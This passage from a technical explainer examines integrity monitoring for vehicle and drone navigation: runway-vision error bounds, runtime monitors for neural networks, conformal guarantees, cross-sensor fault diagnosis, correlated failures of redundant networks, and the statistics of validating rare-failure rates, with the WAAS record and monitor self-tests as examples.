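Here $S$ is the set of points that might be wrong. The slope $g_{S,j}$ is the error that the worst such fault causes per unit of residual it produces, and $\bar\lambda$ is the largest residual the test could miss with the permitted probability. The last term accounts for ordinary pixel noise.

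The simulation had a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, and a camera 1 km in front of it at a height of 150 m. Each coordinate had 1 pixel of noise. With the four corners alone, the protection level along the direction of flight was over 400 m. Adding points along the runway's edges reduced it to about 32 m with 20 points and below 26 m with 30.

Distance along the approach is hard to measure from a head-on view because moving forward shifts the pixels in almost the same way as tilting the nose. Supplying the attitude from another sensor removes most of this ambiguity. At 2 km with four corners, doing so cut the bound along the flight path from over 700 m to under 140 m. The sideways and vertical bounds fell from between 24 and 52 m to about 2.5 and 6 m.

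Those smaller figures are calculated as if the supplied attitude were exact. With the simulated camera, a heading error of 0.04 degrees would shift the sideways position by about 1.7 m at that distance, and the residual test would usually not detect the error. An operational bound would need to include the inertial unit's error.

The fault model is a bigger problem. The paper assumes that each point is wrong with a probability of 10⁻⁴, independently of the others, and permits a total risk of 10⁻⁵. With 20 points, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the permitted risk. If the real fault rate were 10⁻³, that chance would be 19 times the permitted risk, and the monitor would have to test for pairs of wrong points.

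A network that mistakes a taxiway or a painted line for the end of the runway will tend to misplace two corners together. With four corners, the error bound can cover only one faulty corner at a time. The 184 m error moved both far corners, so the bound doesn't cover it, even though the residual test detected it. The paper leaves measuring the fault rate and testing on real runway images to future work.

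### Can a monitor recognise unfamiliar images?

A different approach uses a monitor to reject images on which the network is likely to fail. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three such monitors on a small network that draws a box around the runway.

The first monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors to check that the aircraft is inside the approach cone the system was designed for. The second detects unfamiliar images by measuring brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edge detail. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training data. The third records the network's internal values during correct detections and rejects an image whose values fall outside the recorded ranges.

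The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had never seen. The detector made a mistake on 20.2% of the images. All figures in the table are percentages of the whole test set. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, gives the mistakes a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Mistakes caught | Correct detections rejected | Mistakes caught by random rejection |
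|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors cut the undetected mistakes from 20.2% to 10.5% of images, which sounds useful. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and among those they accepted, the detector was still wrong 17.7% of the time. On ordinary images, only the internal-values monitor was much better than chance. (The other two aren't really designed to find mistakes on ordinary images, and an image outside the operating conditions deserves rejection even if the detector happens to get it right.)

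The ranking reversed when Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. With the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of images. The unfamiliar-image monitor rejected all of them, while the internal-values monitor caught failures on only 4.7% of images. The internal-values monitor gets its evidence from the network, so the noise disrupted both.

The image statistics were not reliable either. With medium defocus blur, they made the monitor reject every image, although the detector was right on more than half. With medium "frosted" blur, the detector failed on 38.6% of images, and the statistics caught only 6.0 percentage points of those failures. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitor still reduces availability too much for safety-critical use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats out-of-distribution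 detectors as one part of a monitor that should also check the sensors, the data flow and the network's conclusions.

### What does a conformal guarantee cover?

*Conformal prediction* is a way to set a bound or an alarm threshold without an error model. Engineers collect $n$ labelled cases that the network didn't train on, calculate its error on each and sort the errors. For a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the bound is the error at rank

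$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 999 images and $\alpha$ = 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 4 pixels, the error on the next image will be at most 4 pixels with probability at least 99%. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so this result holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve.

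The condition, called *exchangeability*, is that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of it "all too common". Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is narrower than it sounds.

A conformal prediction guarantee covers an average over all cases. If 1% of images show fog and the network fails on every one, a 99% guarantee can still hold overall while offering no assurance in fog. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found this pattern in medical imaging. The guarantee held overall on familiar test data but not for each class, and it failed when the mix of classes changed.

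The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time. *SentryVLA* (2026), which applies the method to robot control, states that its guarantee doesn't extend to a whole trajectory. At 30 images a second, a 20-second descent produces 600 images, and a 1% miss rate allows an average of six outside the bound. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) avoids this by treating each complete run of a two-armed robot as one case. Because it sets the threshold from successful runs alone, its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

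Bounding a very small risk takes a lot of data. The rank $r$ can't exceed $n$, so a miss rate of 10⁻⁷ requires about ten million exchangeable cases. With fewer, the bound is infinite.

A change in conditions weakens the guarantee by a calculable amount if engineers can limit the size of the change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that

$$\Pr(\text{error within bound}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \rho$$

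where $\rho$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. A 99% guarantee with $\rho$ = 5% becomes a 94% guarantee, which may still be useful. For a permitted risk of 10⁻⁷, even $\rho$ = 0.1% would allow a risk 10,000 times too high. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes widening the bounds in advance to preserve the guarantee, but that too requires a limit on the change, and nobody can read that limit off the calibration data.

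The vehicle can cause the change itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating the safety margins changes how the controllers behave, which changes the data. Similarly, a drone that slows down and climbs at yellow will see different images from those used to set its threshold.

### Rules around a learned position

Engineers can also supervise the network with ordinary rules, without changing the network itself. *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, by Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, describes such a supervisor for a simulated car. The work, from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler and the company GMV, appeared at the SAFECOMP conference in 2026.

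The car gets its position from a satellite receiver and a pair of cameras. Neural networks find and match features between the camera images, and the software calculates the car's movement from those matches. A Kalman filter combines the two sources, and the supervisor gives each a weight between 0 and 1.

The supervisor sets the satellite position's weight to zero if its protection level stays too large for the width of the road, and does the same to the camera position if an image stays frozen for two seconds. In other cases it reduces the weight gradually, for example when the number of features drops well below its recent average. In poor light, it switches to a different feature-finding network.

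Gomez and colleagues ran 360 simulated scenarios, each with one injected fault. The table gives the root-mean-square position error per scenario:

| Position from | Median scenario | Mean | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, with the rules | 4.9 m | 8.5 m | 84 m |
| Both, with fixed weights | 6.1 m | 23.4 m | 660 m |
| Satellites only | 20.1 m | 62.7 m | 3,140 m |
| Cameras only | 16.2 m | 68.3 m | 1,094 m |

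The rules mostly removed extreme errors. The usual error barely changed, at 1.51 m with the rules and 1.57 m with fixed weights. The thresholds were tuned on a subset of the test scenarios, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than integrity, so it doesn't show how often a large error occurred without a warning.

Many of the camera rules use numbers from the camera software itself, including its feature count and covariance. None of the listed rules compares the satellite position with the camera position. The feature rule can also miss a gradual loss of features, because it compares the latest count with the average of the last ten, which cover two seconds. If fog thickens and the count falls by 5% at each step, the latest count stays at about 79% of that average, and the rule hardly reduces the weight. After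 ten seconds, 92% of the features have gone, a loss that a fixed minimum would catch.

### Which perception faults can cross-checks identify?

A vehicle with a camera, a laser scanner and a radar can compare what each sensor detects. The theory of what such comparisons can reveal goes back to 1967, when Preparata, Metze and Chien studied computers whose processors test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) applied this theory to perception, and Antonante and colleagues extended it two years later.

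They call a system *κ-diagnosable* if the test results always identify every fault correctly, provided there are no more than κ faults. This requires that two different sets of up to κ faults never produce the same results. If every test compares two components, the conditions include

$$\kappa \le \frac{N-1}{2}$$

where $N$ is the number of components that can fail, and each component must take part in at least κ tests. This limits κ to zero for two components and to one for three, which matches the earlier results for two and three estimators.

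The number of faults a monitor is guaranteed to identify depends heavily on how reliable its tests are. Antonante and colleagues analysed the obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, with 18 tests that compare the number, position and type of obstacles. If a test fails whenever anything it compares is faulty, the monitor can always identify up to five faults. If a test might pass when everything it compares is faulty, the number drops to three. If a test might pass even when only some of what it compares is faulty, there is no guarantee.

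In simulated traffic, a probabilistic method correctly classified 93% of the possible faults as present or absent. A simple rule that always attributed the fault to the sensor with the lowest assumed reliability was correct for 92%. Treating any failed test as a fault correctly determined whether anything was wrong 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the probabilistic method, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A monitor that only has to withdraw an estimate may therefore do better by treating any failed test as a fault.

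One scenario shows both the value and the limit of these comparisons. A deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. As the deer came closer, it left the radar's field of view and entered the laser scanner's. The camera and the laser scanner both missed it, so their outputs matched and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

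Antonante and colleagues suggest adding a check over time, since a deer that has just left the radar's field of view is probably still nearby. A vehicle could also keep the alarm active until there is positive evidence to clear it, as it should after any failed check.

Later work looks for ways to get more information from each comparison. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception system should output under each possible fault, and uses the robot's control inputs to make the faults easier to tell apart. In *Integrity Monitoring of Multimodal Perception System for Vehicle Localization*, Balakrishnan, Rodriguez Florez and Reynaud derive protection levels from how well a car's sensors agree.

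Adding sensors can help less than expected. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), radar and laser systems can both fail to separate a stationary object from the background, so using sensors that rely on different physics reduces shared failures but doesn't eliminate them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the sensors' outputs are combined. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than the number of sensors.

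### Does a second network count as a separate check?

Adding a second network costs little because it can use the existing camera. Whether it helps depends on how often both networks fail on the same image. Researchers have begun to develop measures of these shared failures in vision, such as those in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026), but the clearest recent figures come from language models.

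*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting couldn't identify which one.

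*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found less overlap among five models on 500 calculation problems. The correlation between any two models' successes and failures ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65, and the paper suggests that a combination of different models could still be more robust than one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), however, reports little diversity between models to exploit and suggests that similar training data and designs may be responsible.

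Suppose the same correlations held for two runway networks that are each wrong on a fraction $p$ = 1% of images. With correlation $r$, the earlier formula for two programs becomes

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + r\,p\,(1-p)$$

Both networks would then be wrong in 0.39% to 0.65% of cases, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. When the first network was wrong, the second would also be wrong 39% to 65% of the time.

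Two vision networks could make the same mistake less often than two language models do. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, whereas a runway corner can be misplaced in many directions, so two wrong estimates might still differ. But vision networks that share a camera could also make the same mistake more often, because glare and dirt on the lens affect both. The figures from language models don't show how often vision networks fail together, but they are a good reason not to assume that the failures are independent.

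A second network is therefore useful for raising alarms. If the two disagree by more than their normal errors, at least one is wrong, and the monitor can go to yellow. Agreement between them should not be enough for green. Green should also require evidence that didn't pass through a similar network, such as a radar height, a satellite position or a beacon on the ground.

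## How can anyone tell whether the monitor itself works?

Nobody knows the estimator's true error during operation, so engineers judge a monitor on test runs where a more accurate instrument records the true position. They can then check whether the error stayed within the protection level, which is the monitor's bound on the error, at each moment.

### The Stanford diagram

Engineers usually plot the results on a Stanford diagram, which came from the university's WAAS laboratory. Each point represents one moment of the test, with the true error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's online encyclopedia Navipedia, describes the layout. The protection level covers the error at points above the diagonal but not at points below it. A vertical and a horizontal line mark the alert limit.

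Here are five invented points for a task with an alert limit of 10 m:

| True error | Protection level | Region | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 6 m | Normal operation | The bound holds and the vehicle may use the position |
| 3 m | 14 m | Unavailable | The position was good enough, but the monitor couldn't confirm it |
| 8 m | 5 m | Misleading | The bound is wrong, although the error is still tolerable |
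| 13 m | 6 m | Hazardously misleading | The vehicle is using a dangerously wrong position |
| 18 m | 12 m | Unavailable and misleading | The monitor withdrew the position, but its bound was wrong |

The 8 m point did no harm, but it is worth investigating because whatever made the error exceed its bound could produce a larger error next time. A cluster of points just above the diagonal is also a warning. The diagram doesn't show time, so the 13 m point counts as an integrity failure only if the error lasts longer than the time-to-alert without an alarm.

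A diagram that shows no problem when all signals are used can miss larger errors for users who receive only some of them. If one of three beacons is wrong by 6 m, the average of all three is wrong by 2 m, but a vehicle that receives only the faulty beacon and one healthy one is wrong by 3 m. Satellite users also differ in which signals they receive, so Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, plotted every combination of four or more satellites instead of only the full set. One day of data gave 17.3 million combinations, which added about a minute to the processing time on an ordinary PC.

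One trial of the new diagram used a test version of EGNOS that was not approved for safety use. For one day in the Canary Islands, the ordinary diagram showed no error beyond its bound, while the new one showed a huge number. With the operational EGNOS signal, the bounds held for every combination of satellites at six European sites on 12 March 2006.

### What should a test report contain?

A monitor that always raises an alarm detects every fault, so a detection rate means little by itself. The detection rate can mislead even when the false-alarm rate is acceptable. The two invented monitors below are tested on the same 1,000 faults, of which 100 are dangerous because they push the error past the alert limit. Of the dangerous faults, 75 are jumps and 25 are slow drifts. A late warning counts as a miss.

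| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| All faults detected | 98% | 90% |
| Dangerous errors missed | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Dangerous jumps missed | 0 of 75 | 0 of 75 |
| Dangerous drifts missed | 20 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| False alarms per 100 hours | 2 | 1 |
| Warning delay, 95th percentile | 4 s | 3 s |
| Time unmonitored | 2% | 12% |

Monitor A has the higher detection rate but misses ten times as many dangerous errors as monitor B. Most of the errors B misses are harmless. However, B has too little evidence to give a verdict 12% of the time, which the detection rate doesn't show.

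The results by fault type matter because the overall miss rate depends on the mix of faults testers choose. If they had injected as many dangerous drifts as dangerous jumps, A would have missed 40% of the dangerous errors instead of 20%. The false-alarm rate should be given per hour of healthy operation, since a tiny rate per test can still mean dozens of alarms an hour. The delay should be measured from when the error passes the alert limit to when the vehicle receives the warning.

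Satellite operators already separate some of these measures. The *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026), published by ESSP, the company that runs the service, gives availability, integrity events and continuity risk separately for each type of approach. It also includes availability maps with and without 13 to 17 October, the days around a service outage, so readers can see how much those days changed the result.

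### Faults that testers create

Dangerous faults are rare, so testers create them, a method called *fault injection*. They can add an error to recorded sensor data, feed false signals to real equipment, or cover a camera during a test drive. Because they know when the fault began and how large it was, they can directly measure how often the monitor misses a fault and how long it takes to detect one. They should also run the same tests without a fault to count false alarms. Weng, for example, simulated several filters with no faulty satellites, then with one and with two.

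A monitor that catches every injected 50 m jump may miss most 5 m jumps, so testers should vary the size and growth rate of the faults until they find where the monitor starts to fail. The most informative faults pull the estimate past the alert limit while producing as little disagreement as possible for the monitor to detect.

Fault injection can't cover faults that nobody thought of. HAKUTO-R's simulations, for instance, did not adequately cover the terrain along its new route. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem for driverless cars. Even if testers run every scenario on their list, they can't know the chance of a crash in a randomly chosen one without knowing how often each scenario occurs on real roads.

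Finding many faults also doesn't make a system much safer if those faults hardly ever occur. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the software faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a few common faults would help more. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither chosen scenarios nor ordinary driving is always the better test.

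### Thirty million hours

Field records contain real faults at their real frequency, but they need to be extremely long. If dangerous unwarned errors occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million hours, this chance must be at most 5% when $\lambda$ is 10⁻⁷:

$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-7}} \approx 30\ \text{million hours}$$

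Accumulating 30 million hours without a failure would take one vehicle about 3,400 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each operating eight hours a day, would need about ten years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 47 million hours. A significant software update could also make the earlier hours less relevant, because they were recorded on a different version of the system.

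*CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the reliability of learned components, starts from the same difficulty and estimates failure probabilities separately for different situations. This prevents a million hours on clear days from hiding a poor record in fog. But splitting the data leaves less for each situation, so the method still needs a long record.

### How do designers argue past this limit?

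One approach is to split the risk into parts that engineers can measure separately:

$$R = \sum_i \lambda_i\,m_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the rate of dangerous faults of type $i$, and $m_i$ is the probability that the monitor misses such a fault. Suppose a designer wants to show that unwarned drifts occur less than once in ten million hours. If the monitor catches all of 300 injected drifts, the designer can be 95% confident that $m$ is below 1%. If 300,000 hours of sensor records contain no dangerous drift, the designer can be 95% confident that $\lambda$ is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Multiplying the two bounds gives the required 10⁻⁷ per hour. Either bound could be wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%.

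This replaces 30 million hours with 300,000 hours and 300 tests. The saving holds only if the injected drifts are as hard to detect as real ones. If real drifts also corrupt the monitor's reference, as common-cause faults do, $m$ could be close to 1. A fault type missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated risk, however often it occurs.

For ordinary errors, designers rely on overbounds. Inside GNSS's *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes* surveys the conditions under which overbounds on individual measurements give a safe bound on the position.

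Another approach uses what engineers believed before the test. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks an assessor for a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour". It then finds the most pessimistic belief consistent with that statement. For a test without failures, this puts 90% of the probability on a rate of exactly 10⁻⁸ and the other 10% just above the limit being tested. After $T$ hours, the confidence that the rate is below a limit $b$ is at least

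$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,e^{-(b-\varepsilon)T}}$$

where $a$ is the prior confidence and $\varepsilon$ is the rate in the assessor's statement. With $b$ = 10⁻⁷, reaching 95% takes 8.3 million hours instead of 30 million. If the assessor had been only 50% confident at the start, it would take 33 million hours and the prior belief would have saved nothing.

The argument therefore depends on where the 90% came from. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) list tests, development records and experience with similar systems as possible support for such a figure. They acknowledge that these don't lead to one correct value, and advise assessors to check how much the conclusion changes with other defensible values.

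Their main result concerns logs that record a failure without its type. In one example, a vehicle's safety monitor makes almost a trillion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the log records whether the mistake was a miss or a false alarm, the assessor needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence. If the log records only "one failure", the calculation requires about a thousandth as many. The assessor with less information reaches a more optimistic conclusion, even though the method is designed to be conservative in both cases. Testers should therefore log misses and false alarms separately.

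Long failure-free runs can also mislead when conditions persist. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who doubts that successive decisions are independent. As the run gets longer, the guaranteed confidence first rises, then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run could mean either that the monitor is reliable or that it has faced only easy conditions.

Critics say these arguments can be too conservative or inaccurate. GPS World calls aviation's approach very conservative because a system must meet its safety requirements in the worst foreseeable combination of circumstances, not just on average. The resulting bounds can be too wide for other users. Yan and colleagues warn that the calculated risk may not match the actual risk. Zhao and colleagues are wary of models that predict future failures from how often engineers have been finding bugs. Such models can occasionally be seriously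 wrong, and they are especially problematic for very reliable software.

For a new robot, splitting the risk by fault type is more useful than relying on a prior belief, because it shows which number lacks evidence. A prior belief is hard to defend when there are no similar systems to learn from.

### Twenty-five years of WAAS

WAAS has one of the longest public records. The FAA reports no hazardous event since the service opened in August 2000. For the last quarter of 2025 it gives results for 41 sites, including a *safety index*, the protection level divided by the error at the moment of the largest error. The lowest index was 2.97, for horizontal position at Puerto Vallarta in Mexico, so the largest error there was about a third of its bound. (The margin could have been smaller at another moment, when both the error and the bound were lower.)

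To show with 95% confidence that the risk is within the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, this record would have to include 15 million independent approaches without a failure. If an approach lasts 150 seconds, a site operating continuously from August 2000 to the end of 2025 would have recorded 5.3 million such periods, so three sites would seem to be enough.

But neighbouring sites see the same satellites, and successive periods share the same weather in the upper atmosphere. For faults linked to solar storms, 25 years cover only about two solar cycles, so there are far fewer independent trials than periods. Of the 41 sites, 35 are also listed as part of WAAS, and the other six belong to a test network. WAAS calculates its corrections from its own stations' data, so errors at those sites may be smaller than those of an aircraft between them.

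The record is still strong evidence that the bounds are not badly wrong, and no robot has a comparable record. It can't replace the design analysis, because the risk must stay within the permitted limit even in conditions that may not have occurred since 2000.

### What counts as the truth?

Both test runs and field records need a reference for the true position, or *ground truth*. It should be much more accurate than the estimate. A reference as noisy as the estimator makes the measured errors spread 41% more widely than the real ones, while one with a third of the estimator's noise widens the spread by only 5%.

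Rare reference faults are a bigger problem when the target is one failure in ten million hours. Suppose the reference is badly wrong once in 100,000 hours. In 30 million hours it would produce about 300 apparent failures, compared with three real ones if the monitor only just met its target. Somebody would have to investigate each one, and could easily dismiss a real failure as another reference fault.

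The FAA's report has a mild version of this problem. It attributes outlying results at three test sites to the quality of the receivers there, not to the WAAS signal. The explanation is plausible, but evaluators should decide in advance what evidence would justify discarding a result. The FAA also checks the positions of WAAS's reference antennas with two survey services, one American and one Canadian, so an error in one service should make the two disagree.

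The reference must also be separate from both the estimator and the monitor. If all three use a map that is 2 m off, the test shows no error. The ETH Zurich study has the same weakness because it labels an estimate as healthy when other estimators agree with it. For a drone, an optical tracking system on the ground is a better reference than a more expensive satellite receiver on the same airframe, because reflections and spoofing can affect both that receiver and the drone's own.

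When a monitor acts on its own alarms, it also becomes harder to tell whether they were correct. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car has braked doesn't prove that braking was necessary. If a drone lands as soon as the alarm sounds, nobody learns how large the error would have become. Testers can avoid this by letting the monitor log its outputs without acting on them, while a safety pilot watches the drone's true position. In operation, they have to reconstruct what would have happened, and the result depends on the model they use.

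### Is the reported uncertainty credible?

With ground truth, engineers can also check the estimator's covariance. The usual measure is the *normalised estimation error squared*, or NEES:

$$\mathrm{NEES} = e^{\mathsf T} P^{-1} e$$

The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) has the same form as the normalised innovation squared, but uses the true error $e$ and the covariance $P$ of the estimate. If the covariance is right, the average NEES equals the number of components in $e$. For a three-dimensional position and 100 independent test runs, the average should lie between 2.54 and 3.50 in 95% of such experiments. A higher average means that the filter is overconfident, and a lower one that it overstates its uncertainty.

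The earlier example of a 2 cm/s drift shows why ground truth matters. After 500 seconds, the expected normalised innovation squared was 1.04, almost the healthy value of 1. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES), which compares the estimate with the true state, should also be about 1 but was about 960.

Whether a reported uncertainty is credible, or justified by the evidence, is a different question from whether the risk is acceptable, as three hypothetical scenarios from Yan and colleagues show:

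| Scenario | Accuracy | Reported uncertainty | Hazardous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error grows, the system widens its bound and withdraws the position in time | Poor | Can be credible | Avoided |
| The error is small, but the designers ignored a dependence between sensors, so the covariance is too small | Good | Not credible | None at that moment |
| The error exceeds the alert limit and no warning arrives in time | Poor | Needs investigation | Has occurred |

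The last scenario doesn't prove that the system fails its requirement, because the requirement permits a small risk. If the true rate were exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet would have about a 10% chance of at least one hazardous event in its first million hours. An investigation might find an unlucky case the design had allowed for, or a fault the designers hadn't accounted for.

Passing the NEES test doesn't establish integrity either. The test compares the typical size of errors with the covariance, and 100 runs provide almost no evidence about an error that occurs once in ten million hours. A credible filter can also be useless for its task, such as one that correctly reports an uncertainty of 10 m to a drone landing on a small pad.

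### When the monitor itself fails

Some monitors are faulty before deployment because engineers tuned and evaluated their thresholds on the same data. Suppose there are 20 recorded faults, and an engineer tries 20 settings that would each catch 80% of faults in the long run. If the results are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one setting catches 19 or 20 of the recorded faults. The engineer would choose that setting and report a detection rate of at least 95%.

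Engineers can avoid this by setting aside some recordings and not opening them until the thresholds are final. These should come from different days and places than the recordings used to set the thresholds. If engineers divide a single flight at random, almost identical moments end up in both sets and the evaluation is still too favourable.

In service, the most dangerous failure is a monitor that always reports that the estimator is fine, because its output is the same as a healthy monitor's when there is no fault. WAAS uses an expiry time to detect when messages stop arriving. On 14 October 2025, a ground station fault interrupted the messages through one of its satellites for 15 seconds. Receivers on approach must stop using the satellite error bounds after 12 seconds without an update, so a receiver relying on that satellite alone would have stopped using the service.

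An expiry time doesn't catch software that keeps sending new all-clear messages without running its tests. Regular genuine alarms give some reassurance that a monitor works. WAAS sent 156 satellite alerts through one satellite in the 92 days to the end of 2025, so it used its alarm path often, but a drone's monitor might go years without a real alarm.

A reference sensor that freezes while the vehicle is parked can also keep the level green, because its last reading continues to agree with the estimate. The monitor can detect this because the agreement is too close. In the drift example, the gap between the estimate and the withheld reference should have a standard deviation of 2.02 m. If the sensor is working, 60 independent readings should give a measured standard deviation below 1.5 m only about twice in a thousand times, so the monitor can treat such a low value as a sign of a frozen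 sensor. If the noise changes slowly, the monitor needs a longer window to get enough independent readings.

The most direct self-test is for the monitor to add a known error to its own copy of the reference data and check that the alarm reaches the vehicle's control software. Testing with two sizes of error is better than testing with one. If the threshold is 5.55 standard deviations, an added error of nine standard deviations should almost always trigger the alarm, and an added error of two almost never should. A 100 m test error would not reveal a threshold accidentally set several times too high, because it would trigger the alarm anyway.

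An error injected to test the monitor must never reach the estimator, and it must switch off automatically. The vehicle is unmonitored while the test runs. Testing a copy of the monitor avoids that gap, but doesn't show that the one in use is working. Most vehicles can run the test before departure instead.

Frequent testing matters because a broken monitor can go unnoticed until the estimator fails too. If the monitor fails silently at a rate $\lambda_m$ and a test every $\tau$ hours finds each failure, the monitor is broken about $\lambda_m\tau/2$ of the time. Suppose the monitor and the estimator fail independently, each once per 10,000 hours on average. With a test every 1,000 hours, the monitor is broken 5% of the time, and estimator faults go unreported because of a broken monitor at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With a test before every one-hour flight, the rate drops to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per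 hour.

If the self-test fails, the monitor should report "unmonitored" rather than red, because the estimate may still be good. The drone should then stay on the ground.
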